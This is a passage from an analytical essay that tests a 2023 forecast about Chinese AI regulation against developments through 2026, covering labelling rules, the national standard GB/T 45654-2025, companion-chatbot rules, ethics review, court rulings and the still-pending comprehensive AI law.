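Political control could loosen too. Singer and Sheehan suggest that officials may have come to see chatbots as less threatening than social media. A chatbot's forbidden answer about Tiananmen reaches one user at a time, whereas a social media post about it can go viral.

### The comparison with the United States

Roberts and Hine contrasted China with the "laissez-faire" United States, which they considered poorly prepared for AI-generated misinformation. They warned that this could seriously disrupt the 2024 presidential election. Zhang ranked the written rules similarly, telling the news agency AFP that the European Union's were the strictest, the United States' the most lenient and China's in between.

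Companies also face legal risks that don't come from AI legislation. Zhang pointed out that OpenAI, Google and Meta were fighting private lawsuits over copyright, privacy, defamation and discrimination, and that OpenAI was seeking licences from news publishers to avoid more. An American company that trained a model on newspaper articles may therefore have faced more risk from lawsuits than a Chinese competitor did. The comparison works better for labelling, because China had a binding national rule, which the United States lacked.

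A contributor to the 2026 ChinaFile discussion also contrasted China's hands-on approach with the United States' hands-off one, but added that both countries were regulating AI much as they had regulated the internet. China's record on the internet is a good reason to expect more rules. Zhang counts more than thirty Chinese regulations on online content since 2011, a period that includes both good and bad economic years.

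### Refinement or relaxation

Roberts and Hine don't define the "significant relaxation" that they contrast with refinement, so a defender of their view could describe almost any loosening as refinement.

Chinese thinking about regulation makes the distinction harder still. Xue Lan, who chairs a national expert committee on AI governance, argued in an interview with the podcast host Kaiser Kuo, *Agile Governance* (2026), that regulators have to move fast, accept that their rules will be incomplete and stop treating companies as enemies. *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar approach to self-driving cars and financial AI, in which local experiments lead to national standards. Regulators who work this way would expect to revise their rules often, whether to loosen or tighten them.

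The timing of new rules would help test Roberts and Hine's view against Singer and Sheehan's. Singer and Sheehan argue that China loosens control when it feels technologically vulnerable and tightens it when it feels strong, and that the state of the economy usually reinforces this pattern. Roberts and Hine expected the government to keep strengthening its AI rules despite the economic turbulence. New binding duties during a period of weakness would support their view, while a long pause followed by tightening in better times would support Singer and Sheehan's.

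The CAC could also relax the rules through enforcement, without changing their text. Qi expected it to interpret influence over public opinion so broadly that almost every service offered to the public would have to file its algorithm. If the CAC instead let general-purpose chatbots launch without a filing or security assessment, that would be a significant relaxation. Court decisions on copyright and privacy would test Zhang's prediction of leniency.

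The number of chatbots that the CAC approves would be harder to interpret. A rise could mean that the CAC had lowered its standards or that companies had become better at censoring their models.

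## Hine's later work and China's rules from 2024 to 2026

### Governing Silicon Valley and Shenzhen

The full version of *Governing Silicon Valley and Shenzhen*, Hine's comparison of American and Chinese AI governance, appeared in the journal *Digital Society* in 2024. Hine uses the philosophy of technology, which studies how technologies and societies shape each other, to explain why the two countries govern AI differently. She describes the United States as slowly moving towards concrete legislation after years of industry self-regulation, and China as centralising both the development and regulation of AI.

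The Interim Measures mostly fit that account, since a single national text covers generative AI services offered to the public and the CAC controls the registry. But several agencies with different aims bargained over the contents. In *State, society, and market*, Chen and Xu use case studies of content regulation and the protection of minors to reject the common picture of Chinese AI governance as monolithic and state-driven. Their criticism does little to weaken Hine's argument, because Beijing can take over more of the rule-making while companies and scholars continue to influence the rules, as they did in 2023.

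China said it wanted global AI governance with room for different values, while the United States was building a coalition around AI with "democratic values". Hine expected this tension to make international cooperation harder, but argued that a human rights framework allowing for different values could accommodate both countries' systems.

Political speech is the main difficulty for this claim. The Interim Measures ban content that harms the nation's image and require both users and providers to uphold the Party's official values. A human rights framework that permitted these rules would do little for freedom of expression, because protecting it would mean ruling out a central part of the Chinese system.

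The claim is more plausible for rights on which the two countries already agree. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) summarises a 2024 comparison by Giardini and Fritz, who found meaningful alignment on algorithmic discrimination and cybersecurity, but different approaches to content moderation because the countries' political priorities differ. Hine's framework could therefore support agreements on particular subjects, but it seems unlikely to cover the whole of both systems.

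### Standards, labels and the Cybersecurity Law

It is easier to test Roberts and Hine's September 2023 forecast that China was unlikely to relax its regulation of AI significantly. Much of the regulatory work that followed was technical. The Interim Measures require security assessments but do not specify how good a model has to be to pass. The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, began to fill that gap with detailed draft requirements. Singer and Sheehan consider these highly burdensome, but think they gave developers a clearer way to comply.

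The requirements became a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, in April 2025. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that the standard covers a model from the collection of training data through testing to monitoring after release. Its 31 risk categories fall under content safety, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and reliability. These headings closely match the general duties in Article 4 of the Interim Measures, so the standard extends the 2023 rules but adds little new in principle.

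The standard sets numerical thresholds for evaluating models, so a company can test its chatbot against a figure instead of guessing what the CAC means by "effective measures". This partly settles the scholarly dispute over that phrase. Abiri and Huang were right that regulators would look at results, but the thresholds also allow some errors, which the April draft did not.

The standard is formally only "recommended", but it supplies concrete criteria for an assessment that the Interim Measures make compulsory for many services, so a company that ignored it would presumably struggle to pass. Singer and Sheehan report that specialised CAC teams also audited models, mainly checking for high rates of appropriate answers to politically sensitive questions. Generative AI services filed with the CAC rose from 64 in 2023 to 238 in 2024, which Singer and Sheehan take as a sign that China was growing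 more confident in its ability to control models' output.

Regulators adopted the next binding rules, on labelling, in March 2025, and they took effect that September. Providers must attach visible notices to AI-generated content and embed tags in its metadata, the hidden information stored in the file. If someone crops the notice out of an image, software can still recognise it as AI-generated as long as the tag remains. These duties develop the labelling requirements in the deep synthesis rules, which the Interim Measures had simply required providers to follow. Roberts and Hine had singled out watermarks as a benefit of Chinese regulation, and China clearly became stricter on this point.

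The legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, with effect from January 2026, adding language on monitoring and assessing AI risks and on security oversight. The law ranks above anything the CAC can issue, so the amendment gives AI regulation a firmer legal footing. But the newsletter AI Safety in China found that the new clause created no new legal requirements.

### Emergencies and catastrophic risks

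Chinese officials also addressed dangers that the Interim Measures barely mention. TC260 and the national computer emergency response team published an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and a second version a year later. The framework covers the spread of weapons of mass destruction and the loss of human control over AI. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* compares the first version to a declaration and the second to an instruction manual.

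In February 2025, a new national emergency plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In September, TC260 issued guidelines that sort generative AI incidents into ten types and four levels of severity. Under the guidelines, providers should prepare for emergencies, monitor for them, respond, and review their response afterwards.

None of this guidance binds companies as the Interim Measures do. Zhang and colleagues judge that Chinese regulation still deals mainly with harmful content and security. They want regulators to make developers commit in advance to safety measures that apply once a model reaches specified dangerous capabilities. The emergency guidelines refer only briefly to the risks of the most advanced models, according to AI Safety in China.

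Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that the authorities began building a safety benchmark for large models in July 2026, which addresses data leaks and false answers. By late October, AI Safety in China had covered another new safety framework and a set of AI export controls. It did not expect the controls to stop Chinese companies from releasing models for anyone to download.

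### Ethics review

On 2 April 2026, the industry ministry and other departments issued trial measures on AI ethics review. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* describes a three-tier system: ethics committees inside organisations, outside service centres, and government-led expert reviews.

The Interim Measures exempt universities and companies that develop generative AI without offering it to the public, but ethics review covers universities and research institutions. A laboratory could therefore be exempt from the 2023 rules and still have to submit a project to an ethics committee.

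The system also partly overlaps with the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms. Auditing mechanisms now require ride-hailing and food delivery companies to build in human overrides so that algorithms cannot exploit workers.

China's content rules remain in force, and companies now have ethics duties as well. Geopolitechs therefore overstates the change when it describes China as moving from content and security regulation to a system of ethical compliance that officials can audit. The new system was still taking shape in August 2026, when Xin Guobin, a vice minister of industry, said the government was organising several cities to carry out ethics reviews. The state news agency Xinhua (2026) reported his remarks in *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector*.

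### AI companions

The rules on AI companions (chatbots designed to act as friends, partners or relatives) follow the 2023 pattern more closely. The CAC published a draft on 27 December 2025. Like the Interim Measures, the draft applied to services offered to the public in mainland China and excluded companies' internal use, as Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* explains.

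Foreign cases had drawn attention to the problem. Chinese policy discussions often cited the American companion service Character.AI, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), although China had seen no incidents as widely publicised. The second version of the non-binding safety framework then named addiction to humanlike AI products as a risk. Within about three months, the draft of binding rules turned that concern into a long list of compulsory safety features.

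As in 2023, the final text was milder overall than the draft. It still bans virtual partner services for minors and requires parental consent for children under 14, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. The rules, which took effect on 15 July 2026, do not fully settle what happens when people in China reach foreign companion apps through third-party platforms or VPNs, as Digital Doppelganger's *Beijing Is Watching Your Chatbot Girlfriend* points out.

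The companion rules return to the subject of users' dependence on AI, which regulators had cut back in the final text of the Interim Measures. Most of the Interim Measures deal with a chatbot's output and training data, while the companion rules deal with the relationship a user forms with the chatbot, which can do harm even if everything it says is accurate and politically acceptable.

The episode supports Roberts and Hine's argument that a softened draft is a poor guide to the direction of Chinese policy. Regulators made concessions during the consultation, but companion services still ended up with new duties.

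In *China's new AI rules*, Zhao groups the companion and ethics rules with a third measure, on AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user with little oversight. Zhao sees a shift from broad principles to detailed rules based on risk. The Interim Measures had provided for graded supervision but left it to later rules like these. Enforcement may also be changing. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* reports that the authorities have turned from writing rules to active supervision.

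### The comprehensive AI law

China still had no comprehensive AI law in early November 2026. Roberts and Hine had cited plans for such a law as evidence that regulation would get stronger. Sheehan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment in July 2023, also thought China would probably release one "in the years ahead".

In March 2026, the justice minister, He Rong, said that the government would speed up research on AI legislation that year. In May, the State Council said it was working on "comprehensive legislation", according to Phoebe Zhang (2026), in *Surge in AI-related court cases fuels calls for China to clarify its laws*. On 31 July, the technology site IT Home reported in a headline that the state planning agency would accelerate the AI law, but the remarks it quoted were about monitoring risks and managing AI's effects on the economy and jobs.

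The most detailed promise came on 3 November. Wang Ruomeng, a deputy department head at the planning agency, said China would speed up "foundational and comprehensive" AI legislation, the Chinese news outlet Caixin reported. Wang also promised legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, as well as safety standards and ethical guidelines for the whole life cycle of AI systems.

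Despite the promise to go faster, there is still no bill, and at the legislature's usual pace, even one submitted in December 2026 would be unlikely to pass before the middle of 2027.

The word "foundational" may also indicate the law's form. According to AI Safety in China, legal scholars at Nanjing University have proposed a short "basic law" that would set out principles and leave the details to later regulations. If the government chose that form, most of a chatbot company's day-to-day duties would still come from the CAC's existing rules.

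Courts are meanwhile deciding some of the open questions. In a Hangzhou case described in ChinaFile's June 2026 conversation, a company told a man who checked the quality of a language model's work that AI could now do much of his job. It offered him a lower-paid post and dismissed him when he refused. The court found the dismissal illegal and ordered compensation. In a similar case, a Beijing arbitration commission ruled that adopting AI was a voluntary business decision, not an outside shock that could justify ending a contract. These rulings give individuals a kind of protection that the Interim Measures did not include.

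China tightened its regulation through departmental rules, standards and court decisions, without the law that Roberts and Hine had pointed to. The absence of that law weakens one of their reasons more than it weakens their forecast.

### Control and growth

Singer and Sheehan offer the most serious alternative to the forecast by describing Chinese AI policy as a series of swings. In the "Go-Go Era", from 2017 to early 2020, the state invested heavily and regulated little. A crackdown followed, and then a looser "Catch-Up Era". A fourth period began in early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that could compete with the best American ones.

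The dates of the binding rules give this account some support. Regulators issued three sets in under two years, then took twenty months to adopt the next, on labelling. They adopted it soon after DeepSeek's success had restored official confidence.

During the looser period, the planning agency also gained influence over other ministries' rules. New regulations had to be assessed for their likely economic effects, including on business confidence. In the title of an article that Singer and Sheehan cite, the legal scholar Zhang Linghan calls the failure to develop "the greatest threat to security".

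Still, the Interim Measures remained in force during the pause, hundreds of services went through the CAC's filing system, and TC260 was writing the requirements that became the 2025 standard. The looser period was not a "significant relaxation" if that means removing duties that companies already had. But if the term includes a marked slowdown in new rules and a friendlier attitude to industry, Roberts and Hine were at least partly wrong about 2023 and 2024.

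The period since early 2025 is harder to assign to either side. Singer and Sheehan note that the two forces behind the swings had diverged for the first time since 2017, with Chinese AI looking strong and the economy looking weak. Venture capital for Chinese AI start-ups fell by almost half in the first quarter of 2025 compared with a year earlier. Control over DeepSeek still tightened. Provincial officials reportedly screened investors before they met the company's leaders, and some employees reportedly handed in their passports.

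Singer and Sheehan thought that a better economy would make further controls more likely. In June 2026, a contributor to the ChinaFile conversation was still describing a gap between China's technological strength and its broader economic weakness. By then the ethics rules were out and the companion rules were about to take effect. New duties during a weak economy fit Roberts and Hine's prediction, but they also fit the theory of swings if technological confidence now counts for more than growth. A better test would be a period in which Chinese leaders again felt that they were falling behind technologically. If binding rules kept coming at the same pace during that period, the theory would be hard to defend.

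### Hine's statements in 2025 and 2026

Hine returned to the subject in *AI's Great Power Paradox*, an article for the Australian Institute of International Affairs written after the United States and China published AI action plans in July 2025. It describes China as "more consistent in its governance strategy, even as it experiments at the margins". In Hine's view, China's rules on algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI and facial recognition all reflect one priority, balancing the "twin miracles" of economic development and social stability.

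Here Hine applies the 2023 argument to a longer record and does not mention a period of looser control. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a government can pursue the same two aims for years while changing how much it emphasizes each. But a company planning a product would care about those changes, and it could learn little from the word "consistent" about what to expect next year.

Hine also writes that a more centralised approach, with separate laws for particular technologies, has replaced early "fragmented authoritarianism", a term for a one-party system in which competing agencies bargain over policy. The introductory page of Hine's China AI Bulletin calls China a "regulatory" superpower but describes its regulation as "fragmented across agencies". The page is unsigned, so the wording may not be Hine's. The industry ministry issued the ethics rules and the CAC issued the companion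 rules, which suggests that central authorities have taken charge but have not become a single regulator.

Hine was less hopeful about cooperation in 2025 than in the *Digital Society* article. Hine thought geopolitical disputes were probably too entrenched for China and the United States to govern AI in harmony, and doubted that the Trump administration would agree to substantive global talks. The remaining chance for cooperation came largely from the two countries' dependence on each other. China processes about 90 per cent of the world's rare earth minerals, while the American company Nvidia has 92 per cent of the market for the processors used in AI, so neither country can easily cut the other off.

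Hine also writes more directly about repression in the article than in the 2023 piece with Roberts. Hine points out that China claims to serve people everywhere but excludes its domestic critics, including the Uighurs of Xinjiang, whom it subjects to AI-enabled surveillance and detention. This strengthens the objection to Hine's human rights framework, which Hine does not answer in the article.

Hine also took part in the June 2026 ChinaFile conversation. One comment there, probably Hine's judging by its subject, compares three drafts of an AI law by scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, the China University of Political Science and Law, and Nanjing University. The drafts differ on who should pay when AI causes harm. The Academy's draft would require providers to prove that they were not at fault, while the Nanjing draft would divide liability among developers, providers and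 users according to their fault, their control over the system and their contribution to the harm. The Academy's draft would also impose a penalty of at least twelve months' wages on companies that retaliate against employees who report safety concerns, and would require AI agents to let users withdraw their authorisation.

The comment is more cautious about such drafts than Roberts and Hine were in 2023. According to the comment, the drafts' adoption is "uncertain" and they are valuable partly as a source of ideas for other countries, though they are still likely to influence narrower Chinese rules. If Hine wrote the comment, she changed her view of how China will legislate. Her central view, that China keeps adjusting a lasting balance between development and control, was the same in 2025 as in 2023.
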